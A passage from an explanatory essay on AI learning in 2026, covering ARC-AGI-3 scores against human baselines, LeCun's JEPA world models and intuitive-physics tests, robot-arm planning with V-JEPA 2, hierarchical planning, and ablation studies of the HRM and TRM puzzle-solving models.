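If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An AI that finished the first three levels as efficiently as people would get 6/15, or 40%, but only 10% if it took twice as many actions. An AI can therefore have a fair amount of success and still score low, and the scores aren't a direct ratio of sample efficiencies.

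A score of 100% is also harder to reach than it sounds, because the median leaves out everyone who gave up. The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each game, and published the results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. At least two people solved each game, which is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of them.

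### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the games came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. By November, one had scored 100%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
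| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The March figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both July scores from The Decoder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100%, along with 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Those last two scores presumably came from adapted setups too.

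The two setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older material when the input gets too long. This difference became the subject of a public dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

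The foundation now reports both scores. It prefers the standard setup for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that even when an AI solved a game, it would need much more exploration than a person.

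Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It wrote down where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate test, where it could also run programs, it wrote one to find its way through a maze with guards. It then added a program for fighting, another for guards that moved, and a fourth that checked its predictions against what happened. This is the same loop as in the corridor, with records, a world model, imagined moves and corrections. But here the world model is a short program that Astra writes and revises during the game, so it doesn't need thousands of training steps. *Schema* (2026) describes a system built around writing programs to explain an unknown environment. The program by Tsividis and colleagues also searched for rules, but people had given it the language to write them in, while Astra had learned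 its language in pretraining.

Running Astra also takes a lot of computing. With the adapted setup, running it on 55 of the hidden games cost about $18,800, or $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

These games may not have been entirely new to the models. The foundation found signs that companies had, deliberately or not, trained on its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes. A company could also generate thousands of games that look like ARC-AGI-3 and train on those. The Decoder reports that the foundation attributed Opus 5's jump in July to better reasoning, and the hidden games differ from the public ones by design. But if the models were trained on similar games, we should compare them with people who play a lot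 of puzzle games rather than with the general public.

### What the games leave out

Even with that reservation, a pretrained model can now learn an unfamiliar game from as few trials as a person. That is strong evidence against neural networks being slow learners in every sense. It also weakens Patel's argument that pretrained models aren't really like educated adults because they don't learn new skills easily. They now learn easily, at least when the skill is small. People took a median of eight minutes to finish one of these games, and the rules never change or involve chance. Patel was thinking of professional skills that take people months to learn, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can build up that much knowledge from its own experience.

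The result also doesn't reflect how much data pretraining took. If two models each need 50 actions to finish a new game, ARC-AGI-3 gives them the same score, even if one was pretrained on 200 million tokens and the other on 50 trillion. The benchmark counts actions from the first move, just as the 20 hours of driving practice are counted from the first lesson.

The pretraining data probably matters a great deal. In the foundation's first two puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another from a few examples of each rule. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, a small network that has no pretraining and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% to 34% of the first set and about 4% of the second, whereas GPT-6.2 solves 98.5% and 95.8%. The two systems also differ enormously in size and compute,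 so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone. But CompressARC shows that some of these rules can be learned from a handful of examples with no earlier data.

The BabyLM models, trained on roughly as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, don't reliably develop in-context learning, but a child that age can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. With current methods, machines seem to match people's speed on a new task only after training on far more text than any person could read, and nobody has shown how to get the same ability from the amount of data a child gets.

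## What do AI systems lack in understanding the physical world?

Nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 games happens by chance, but in a kitchen, steam drifts and water splashes in ways nobody can predict in detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Dædalus*, LeCun argues that this unpredictability explains why AI does so much better with text than with a dinner table. For at least ten years before language models took off, he had been trying to teach networks how the world works by having them predict video. He was surprised when simple prediction worked so well for text and so much less well for video.

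A language model can give every possible next token a probability, because its vocabulary might have only 100,000 tokens. But there are about 10^473,000 possible colour pictures of just 256 by 256 pixels, so no network could list a probability for each.

A network could instead give a single best guess for every pixel, but the picture would be blurred. Suppose a ball at the bottom of a ramp is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5. The same is true on the right, so the network predicts two half-transparent balls.

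Most of the error also comes from things that don't matter. Suppose the ball covers 100 pixels, and a tree in the wind behind it covers 20,000. If each pixel can contribute at most 1 to the error, losing the ball completely adds 100. Reducing the error on every tree pixel by 0.01 reduces the total by 200, so training rewards slightly better predictions of the leaves twice as much as keeping track of the ball.

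LeCun wants machines to predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out the details that nobody could predict. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas without using the position of any molecule. In his view, knowing what to ignore underlies both science and intelligence.

The point about probabilities is weaker than it sounds. A passage of 1,000 tokens also has too many possible versions to list, about 10^5,000, but language models avoid this by predicting one token at a time. Video generators can use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, so they can produce one sharp ball, on the left in one attempt and on the right in another. LeCun's slides include such methods, but he still advises researchers to abandon generative models, which produce the full text or picture. Yet Dreamer 4 generates video accurately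 enough for an agent to practise Minecraft in it. The point about wasted effort is harder to answer, because a generator has to learn the leaves as well as the ball, and a real garden has more leaves than Minecraft.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a network uses to describe its input. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explain how the video version, V-JEPA, learns in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*:

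1. Hide part of a clip. The training program cuts the clip into small patches and removes large blocks of them.
2. Describe what is left. A network called the context encoder turns the visible patches into representations.
3. Describe the original. A second network of the same design, the target encoder, does this for the full clip, including the hidden patches.
4. Predict. A third network, the predictor, receives the context encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts how the target encoder has represented those patches.
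5. Compare and adjust. The error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual numbers, ignoring their signs. Training changes the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

If the target encoder describes a hidden patch as (0.9, −0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.7, 0.1), the error is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. (The largest V-JEPA 2 model uses 1,408 numbers instead of two.) The network never has to produce a pixel. If it can't predict where a leaf will be, it can reduce the error by leaving the leaf's position out of the description.

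But the network could also leave out everything. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor can output (0, 0) too and have zero error, although the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have two main ways to prevent it.

V-JEPA uses the first, distillation. Training never adjusts the target encoder directly. Instead, after each step, every parameter in it moves slightly toward the matching parameter in the context encoder:

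new target parameter = α × old target parameter + (1 − α) × context parameter

If α is 0.999, the target moves 0.1% of the way. The training program therefore can't reduce the error by changing the target to suit the prediction. This works well in practice, but a constant output would still have zero error, so minimizing the error doesn't by itself rule out collapse.

The second way is to add a penalty for representations that are too alike. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a loss of this kind:

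loss = prediction error + λ × R

R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. One version, SIGReg, penalizes the encoder when the representations of many different inputs don't form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. It projects the cloud onto many lines and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. This method doesn't need a separate target encoder.

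JEPA doesn't fully solve the problem of the ball on the ramp, because its predictor normally makes only one prediction. If the encoder records which way the ball went, the best prediction is again somewhere between left and right. If the encoder leaves out the direction, a robot lacks the information it needs to catch the ball. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a JEPA that predicts probabilities instead, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

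### Networks and impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. In the impossible one, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. If babies look longer at that scene, they presumably expected something else.

Garrido and colleagues used this method on V-JEPA. The network was given the start of a clip and predicted the representations of the following frames. The researchers measured the distance between each prediction and the representation of the actual frames, and called this distance surprise. In each pair of clips, they counted the one with more surprise as the network's answer for which clip was impossible. Nobody had trained the network for this task, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

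V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random parameters. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video, although they were tested differently, by being asked which of two clips was impossible. On a hidden part of IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. For every model, the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best score, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

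V-JEPA was best at detecting that a single object had vanished or changed shape. It was no better than an untrained network at detecting impossible collisions or one solid object passing through another. On gravity, it did clearly better than an untrained network on the GRASP benchmark but not on InfLevel. The version tested had trained on about 15 years of tutorial videos. LeCun says in the interview that at around eight months, or roughly 2,700 waking hours, babies work out that everything falls. They also experiment by throwing toys off a high chair and watching them drop.

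Much less video was enough for some of this. Trained on 128 hours, about 12 days of a child's waking life, V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every property tested in that comparison. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects. This is evidence against the need for inherited priors, but the network went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times, while a baby sees each day once.

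The result also didn't carry over to a harder test. IntPhys 2 has realistic shadows, objects that naturally block one another from view and, in some clips, a moving camera. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested four networks on it:

| Network | What it predicts | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | Over a million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
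| V-JEPA | Representations | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA | Representations | 472 hours from three children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| People | | | 96% |

None of the networks did much better than guessing. Comparing the last two, which had the same data, can't settle whether it is better to predict representations or pixels, because neither learned enough to pass the test. V-JEPA 2 had thousands of times as much video as the others and gained nothing from it on this test, which is evidence against the idea that more video is all that's missing.

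The test may understate what the networks learned. Su and colleagues compared pairs of clips frame by frame and found that the surprise was nearly the same for the possible and the impossible clip, so a little noise could change the answer. They suspect that video alone isn't enough and that a learner also needs to know how its own movements change what it sees. Garrido and colleagues suggest something similar about collisions, and add that V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

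### Planning with 62 hours of robot data

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) added movements in a second stage of training. After the encoder had learned from video, they froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next picture from the current picture and the arm's next movement. The recordings had no labels for what the arm was supposed to do or whether it succeeded.

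The researchers give the robot arm a photograph of the result they want. The planner tries 800 random movements in the world model and measures how far each predicted representation is from that of the photograph. It keeps the best movements, draws 800 new ones near them, and does this ten times. The arm then makes the best movement, of up to about 13 centimetres, takes another picture and plans again.

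The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a program that imitates recorded movements and doesn't plan. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from the collection the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
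| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did much better on most tasks that involved an object. (It is odd that it moved the box more often than it grasped it, since moving the box includes a grasp. The two tasks used different goal photographs, and 20 trials leave a lot of room for chance.)

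Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, after retraining it on the robot recordings. With Cosmos, the robot reached the right position in 80% of trials but never succeeded in moving an object from one place to another. Choosing each movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. At those speeds, moving a cup takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos. These results support LeCun's view that generating every pixel wastes effort. They are weaker evidence that a video generator can't learn how a cup behaves, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

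The 62 hours are impressive, but they came after a million hours of video, so the system used a lot of data overall. Like Dreamer 4, it learned mostly by watching, so only a little of the data had to include actions. The researchers also helped a good deal. For moving an object, they supplied photographs of the intermediate steps because the system couldn't plan that far ahead. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

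### JEPA in 2026

More recent JEPAs try to do without the million hours of internet video. In his April slides, LeCun credits SIGReg to members of his company, AMI Labs, and presents LeWorldModel, a world model trained with it. LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor learn together from the start on data from the task itself, so it doesn't need an encoder pretrained on internet video. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* builds on LeWorldModel and has it predict the outcome of whole skills instead of single movements.

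V-JEPA 2's search is slow because it starts each plan from random movements, most of which are useless. *LeWAM* (2026) addresses this by training one model both to propose sensible movements and to predict their results, so the planner has fewer bad options to check. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies a JEPA to self-driving. These systems show that LeCun's approach has spread to several kinds of control, but learning one task from data on that task falls far short of a ten-year-old's general understanding of objects.

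The survey of world models also covers two studies that bear more directly on his diagnosis. One found that the representations inside video world models are useful for choosing actions because the models learned to predict, not because they learned to reconstruct their input. The other found that JEPAs can plan because they both predict representations instead of pixels and take the action into account. So what the network predicts does seem to matter, at least for planning.

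### Could scale teach generative models physics?

People who expect generative models to learn physics can draw the opposite conclusion from LeCun's example of the ball and the tree. On this view, training first improves a network's predictions of the leaves, but the leaves move partly at random, so those predictions eventually become as good as they can be. The network can then reduce its error most by predicting the ball better. To show the ball coming out from behind a screen at the right moment, it has to keep track of where the ball is and how fast it is moving. A network that ignores the ball, on this view, is too small or hasn't trained for long enough.

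If this is right, generating pixels takes extra compute but doesn't prevent understanding. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out that pixel predictors or language models can learn intuitive physics, and that larger video generators might have learned some. The studies they cite found that video generators still had an incomplete grasp of physics, but those studies date from 2024 and early 2025. The language models they tested are also several generations old.

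Current models do far better on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. By November, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* calls this significant progress in six months.

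The models are less reliable than those scores suggest. The average for the best five fell to 86% when a model had to answer four closely related versions of a question correctly and consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. More reasoning before answering helped much less with these questions than with text. This makes sense, because a model that has misread the picture can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer.

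Humanity's First Exam provides little evidence about physics itself, since only 16 of its 544 questions cover topics like gravity and object permanence. But in other recent tests, models also have more trouble with seeing than with logic. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that need visual intuition. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to not working out something the picture implied but didn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so these are mostly shared weaknesses rather than random errors.

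The gap is largest when a task requires looking at a picture again and again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. That score may not reflect what the newest models can do, since OpenAI's later models did far better than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3.

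Results from this autumn still show a gap between people and AI models. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people averaged 70% on 13 spatial tasks, and the best model averaged 51.5%. Giving the same answer to every question in a task would have scored up to 37%. On one task, people got 93% and no model got more than 7%. The models often judged individual details correctly but didn't combine them into a correct answer. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), from November, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, in colour perception. Before Astra was added, none of the eight models had solved 16% of the 2,876 problems in three attempts.

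Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games so well that the main thing language models lack may be a reliable way to turn a messy picture into a correct description of what is in it, rather than the ability to reason about moving objects. That partly supports LeCun's long-held view that the representation is the hard part, but not his advice to give up on language models, since they already reason well once they have a good description.

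Assran and colleagues combined the two approaches by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder, which was trained without any text, to a language model. The combined system got the best results among models with about 8 billion parameters on several tests of answering questions about videos. But the same family of encoders did no better than chance on IntPhys 2, so connecting one to a language model wouldn't by itself provide a ten-year-old's understanding of the physical world.

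## Is planning at several levels of detail the missing ability?

V-JEPA 2's robot arm could move a cup to a new place only because researchers supplied photographs of the steps in between. People work out such steps themselves, even for jobs that take days. LeCun illustrates this with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The coarsest plan is to get to an airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes its own goal, which he can reach by going down to the street and taking a taxi. To get to the street he has to stand up and walk to the lift, and to stand up he has to lean forward and straighten his legs. The most detailed level of the plan consists of signals to single muscles.

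Hierarchical planning means planning in coarse steps first, then breaking each into finer steps, down to single movements. Each level involves different decisions, which set the subgoals for the level below. Someone planning a trip from an office in New York to Paris chooses between Newark and JFK airports at the top level, and between hailing a taxi and calling one at the level below. The traveler can leave most of the detail, such as which foot to put on the escalator in Paris, until later.

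### Why small steps are hard to search

Suppose a robot has to cross a building in 30 steps and can go in any of four directions at each step. There are 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences. A computer checking a billion per second would take 37 years to check them all, and a 31st step would raise that to 146 years.

Now suppose the robot can aim for a landmark every five steps. Each stretch has 4^5, or 1,024, possible sequences, so six stretches take 6,144 checks. If the robot also has to choose each landmark from four candidates, that adds 4^6, or 4,096, checks, for a total of 10,240 instead of 10^18.

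The number of ways to choose landmarks also grows exponentially, so a long journey needs more than two levels. A 12-hour trip at ten movements per second takes 432,000 movements. If every step divides into five finer ones, about eight levels are enough, because 5^8 is 390,625. With four options per step, each five-step plan has 4^5, or 1,024, possible sequences. If the traveller works out only the first step of each plan in more detail, it checks about 8 × 1,024, or 8,192, sequences before setting off.

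This arithmetic somewhat overstates the work flat search requires, because many sequences of steps lead to the same square. Stepping left and then right returns a robot to where it started, and on an open floor it can reach only 1,861 squares within 30 steps. A program that records the squares it has visited needs to check each one only once. But nobody can list all the states of a kitchen in this way. Hierarchical planning can also fail, since the top level may choose a subgoal that the bottom level can't reach.

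Small prediction errors also add up over a long flat plan, and the best route may lead away from the goal for a while. A planner in Manhattan that always moved closer to Paris would never go to Newark airport, because Newark is to the west and Paris is to the east. A robot arm has the same problem when it must fetch a cup before carrying it to the position shown in the goal photograph.

### Options and hierarchical JEPA

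*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave reinforcement learning a formal version of coarse steps, called options. An option has a set of situations in which it can start, a rule for what to do along the way, and a condition for stopping. For example, "take the lift to the ground floor" can start in front of a lift and stops when the doors open at the bottom. The rule also covers what to do if the lift stops at the third floor, so the option isn't a fixed sequence of movements. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, gives examples ranging from muscle twitches to travelling to a distant city.

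A program can learn how good an option is in much the same way as it learns about a single action. If an option lasts k steps, earns rewards r1 to rk and ends in situation s′, the program moves its estimate of the option's value toward

r1 + γ × r2 + … + γ^(k−1) × rk + γ^k × V(s′)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and V(s′) is the estimated value of s′. A single action has k = 1, so the program can compare options and actions on the same scale.

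In the 100-square corridor with a coin at the end, a player pressing left and right at random takes about 9,900 presses to find the coin. Suppose we add the option "keep pressing right until something stops you". A player choosing at random among left, right and this option will pick it after three choices on average, and it leads straight to the coin. If γ is 0.99, the option is worth 0.99^98, or 0.37, from the first square, and the program can learn this from one game. But whoever supplied the option had a good idea of where the coin was. The formula shows how to use options but not which ones to have. Options supplied by people are a prior, and a program that has to discover its own needs experience to do so.

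The other main proposal is LeCun's hierarchical JEPA, a stack of predictors that each work with their own representation. He described it in a 2022 position paper as a way for machines to represent both what they perceive and what they plan to do at several levels of abstraction (abstract reproduced in Benzon, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*). Options make decisions less frequent but keep the full description of the world, while a hierarchical JEPA also makes the description coarser at each higher level.

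In his interview with Manyika, LeCun explains that the higher levels can predict further ahead because they leave out detail. For example, most New Yorkers can predict roughly how long the taxi will take, even though nobody can predict whether a particular traffic light will be red. LeCun and Manyika don't settle how a system should decide which level to use for a given problem.

### What researchers have built

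*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds one coarse level to V-JEPA 2's robot planner. The coarse world model learned from stretches of robot video up to four seconds long. A second network compresses the movements in each part of a stretch into a "macro-action" of four numbers. The coarse planner searches for macro-actions that would lead to the scene in the goal photograph. The fine-grained planner then uses the first state predicted along the way as its goal, instead of a photograph supplied by a person.

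The researchers ran 50 trials with each object and 35 with drawers. They also added a coarse level to two other world models, one for pushing a T-shaped block into position and one for navigating unfamiliar mazes.

| Task | Flat planner | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm: the same with a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
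| Simulation: push a block, goal 25 time steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Simulation: push a block, goal 75 time steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulation: mazes with the longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The flat and two-level planners for the arm used the same fine-grained model and training data, so the coarse level almost certainly caused the improvement. The scores for the cup and box are close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2 reached with photographs supplied by people, although the tests weren't identical. In the block task, adding the coarse level improved results more than enlarging the flat model did, and the two-level planner needed as little as a third of the computing for each plan.

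A program called π0.5-DROID, which imitates recorded movements and follows instructions in everyday language, could also move the cup. It succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box, but it had used about 77 times as much training data as the hierarchical planner.

This planner uses the same representation at both levels, so it tests only part of LeCun's proposal. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, adds the rest by giving each level its own representation. Each level also takes steps twice as long as the level below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with a flat LeWorldModel, 73% with three levels and 63% with four.

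As LeCun predicted, the higher levels dropped the positions of the robot's legs and kept its place in the maze, which made progress easier to judge. At the lowest level, nearly all distant places looked equally far from the goal, so the planner could hardly tell whether it was getting closer until it was nearly there. At the higher levels, the measured distance increased steadily along the corridors. To test how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues kept the flat planner but measured distance in the higher-level representations. With the three-level model, the best score was then 22%, compared with 73% when the higher levels also set subgoals. Most of the gain in that model therefore required dividing the route into subgoals.

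The useful kind of forgetting appeared when some things in the scene changed much faster than others, as a robot's legs do compared with its position, but hardly at all in tasks that involved handling objects. In real robot video, the room differed between recordings but stayed still within each one, so it was easier to predict than the moving arm. The network learned to represent the room and left out the arm, which made its plans worthless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer which action came between two successive representations. Adding a second level then improved the plans, but the researchers only compared them with recordings of human operators and didn't run them on a robot.

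Another design, *FF-JEPA* (2026), learns to propose subgoals from recorded demonstrations and needs no goal photograph. It has preliminary results on the block-pushing task.

All these systems plan over short periods compared with a trip to Paris. If steps doubled in length at each level, getting from a tenth of a second to 12 hours would take about 19 levels above the lowest. Their steps also have fixed or randomly chosen lengths, whereas a person's subgoals end when something happens, such as the taxi arriving.

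### Plans written in words

Language-model agents already work on much longer tasks, often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more and involve hundreds of edits and commands. In his slides, LeCun describes such agents as choosing the next action directly from the current situation, without predicting its effects. In the interview, he acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate sequences and pick the best, but says these are no longer pure language models. In the ARC-AGI-3 maze, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to plan its route and checked its predictions against what happened, so it doesn't fit the description in his slides either.

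A written plan can do much of what options and hierarchical JEPA are meant to do. An agent adding a payment page to a website can list five tasks, expand the first into changes to particular files, and then write the code. The task "Make the tests for the payment form pass" is almost an option, because it has a starting point, a flexible way of working and a clear stopping condition. It also leaves out detail, as a higher-level representation should.

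Software suits this approach unusually well. Files, functions and tests already have names, a command normally does the same thing each time, and an error message often arrives within seconds. In physical work, words stop being useful at a coarser level of detail. "Pick up the glass" is a good subgoal, but a sentence can't specify how much harder a finger should press as a wet glass starts to slip.

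The humanoid tests suggest the same problem. The language models that failed nearly every dishwasher trial could presumably have listed the steps for loading one. In the experiment with the bottles, better controls alone doubled the model's success rate. Language probably already gives household robots most of the upper levels of a hierarchy. They lack reliable levels between a sentence and a motor command, which cover periods from a fraction of a second to several seconds. The learned planners work in that range, and Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting the planners' top level to language.

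Such a combination would also need a way for the lower levels to correct the upper ones. A written plan might require the robot to put a pan on a shelf where its hand doesn't fit, and the robot should find that out before it picks up the pan. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists this kind of feedback as future work.

### A hierarchy copied from the brain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tried another kind of hierarchy. Some areas of the brain change their activity slowly and others quickly, which the researchers thought helps people reason. Their model, HRM, is a network with a slow module meant for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. It doesn't set subgoals or search through actions. In the version they tested, the fast module updates twice, then the slow one updates once. After two of these cycles, the model converts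 the slow module's state into an answer. An outer loop then repeats the process from where it stopped, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each round and adjusts the parameters.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters, no pretraining and about 1,000 examples, while the language model o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. This result seemed to be direct evidence that a mechanism from the brain could replace both data and model size.

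The ARC Prize Foundation tested this in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation called impressive for its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although it was untuned and used less compute.

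The outer loop mattered far more. Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. The benefit came mainly during training. A model trained with 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even with only one round at test time. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) studies a different design and also reports that training with repeated corrections seems to be a main driver of performance.

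The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out the altered versions of each puzzle. The training program created up to 1,000 of these per puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours. They contain no new puzzles, but they give the network the prior that such changes don't affect the rule. The training data also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to be predicted. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 puzzles alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with all the training puzzles. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label it has seen in training, so unlike a person, it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

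### Simplifying the model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and removed the second network. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single network with two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of internal notes, updates the notes several times, revises the answer and repeats. She argues that HRM's slow state was simply the answer and its fast state the notes, so that "hierarchy is not needed". TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize summed up as the "Year of the Refinement Loop". (GPT-6.2 now solves nearly all of both sets, with vastly more data and compute.)

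She also put HRM's features back into TRM one at a time and measured the effect on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM, tracing errors back through only the last updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |
| TRM with as few updates per round as HRM | 73.7% |
| TRM with attention layers, as in HRM | 74.7% |
| TRM without averaging its parameters during training | 79.9% |
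| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |

The largest effect came from how far back the training program traces each error, a technical detail that has nothing to do with fast and slow thinking. But the five losses in the table add up to about 70 points, more than twice the 32 points by which TRM beat HRM, so we can't read them as shares of that lead. The features interact, so the effect of each one depends on which others are already in place.

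Mistakes in the data can also look like weaknesses in a method. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) found that TRM's training program for mazes flipped each maze together with its solution. Many mazes have several equally short routes, and the flipped route often wasn't the one the answer key would give for the flipped maze. With correct solutions and a slightly different training recipe, TRM solved 94.5% of the mazes instead of the published 85.3%. That gain is about as large as the one from HRM to TRM on the same test, from 75% to 85%.

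Glass and colleagues did find that mixing fast and slow activity helps. They merged TRM's answer and notes into one state. When every part of that state changed at full speed, the model learned 99% of its training puzzles but solved only 55% of new Sudokus. Slowing the whole state raised that to 82%, and giving its parts a range of speeds raised it to 91%. Glass and colleagues argue that slow changes keep the network from memorising its training puzzles. Wang and colleagues had instead argued that HRM's slow module keeps the fast one from settling too early. They also reported that the two modules differed in much the same way as higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, but acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

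So a mechanism can be useful for a reason other than the one its inventors gave, and we can't tell which reason is right from its resemblance to the brain. We can find out by replacing the named part, keeping everything else the same and giving the replacement as much compute. The two-level robot planner did much better than HRM's hierarchy in this kind of comparison, but its success also depended on more than having two levels. In the mazes with medium-length routes, it succeeded 95% of the time when the coarse level used compressed macro-actions and 52% when it used the same movements uncompressed, compared with 84% for the flat planner.

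## Why do robots and self-driving cars need so much data?

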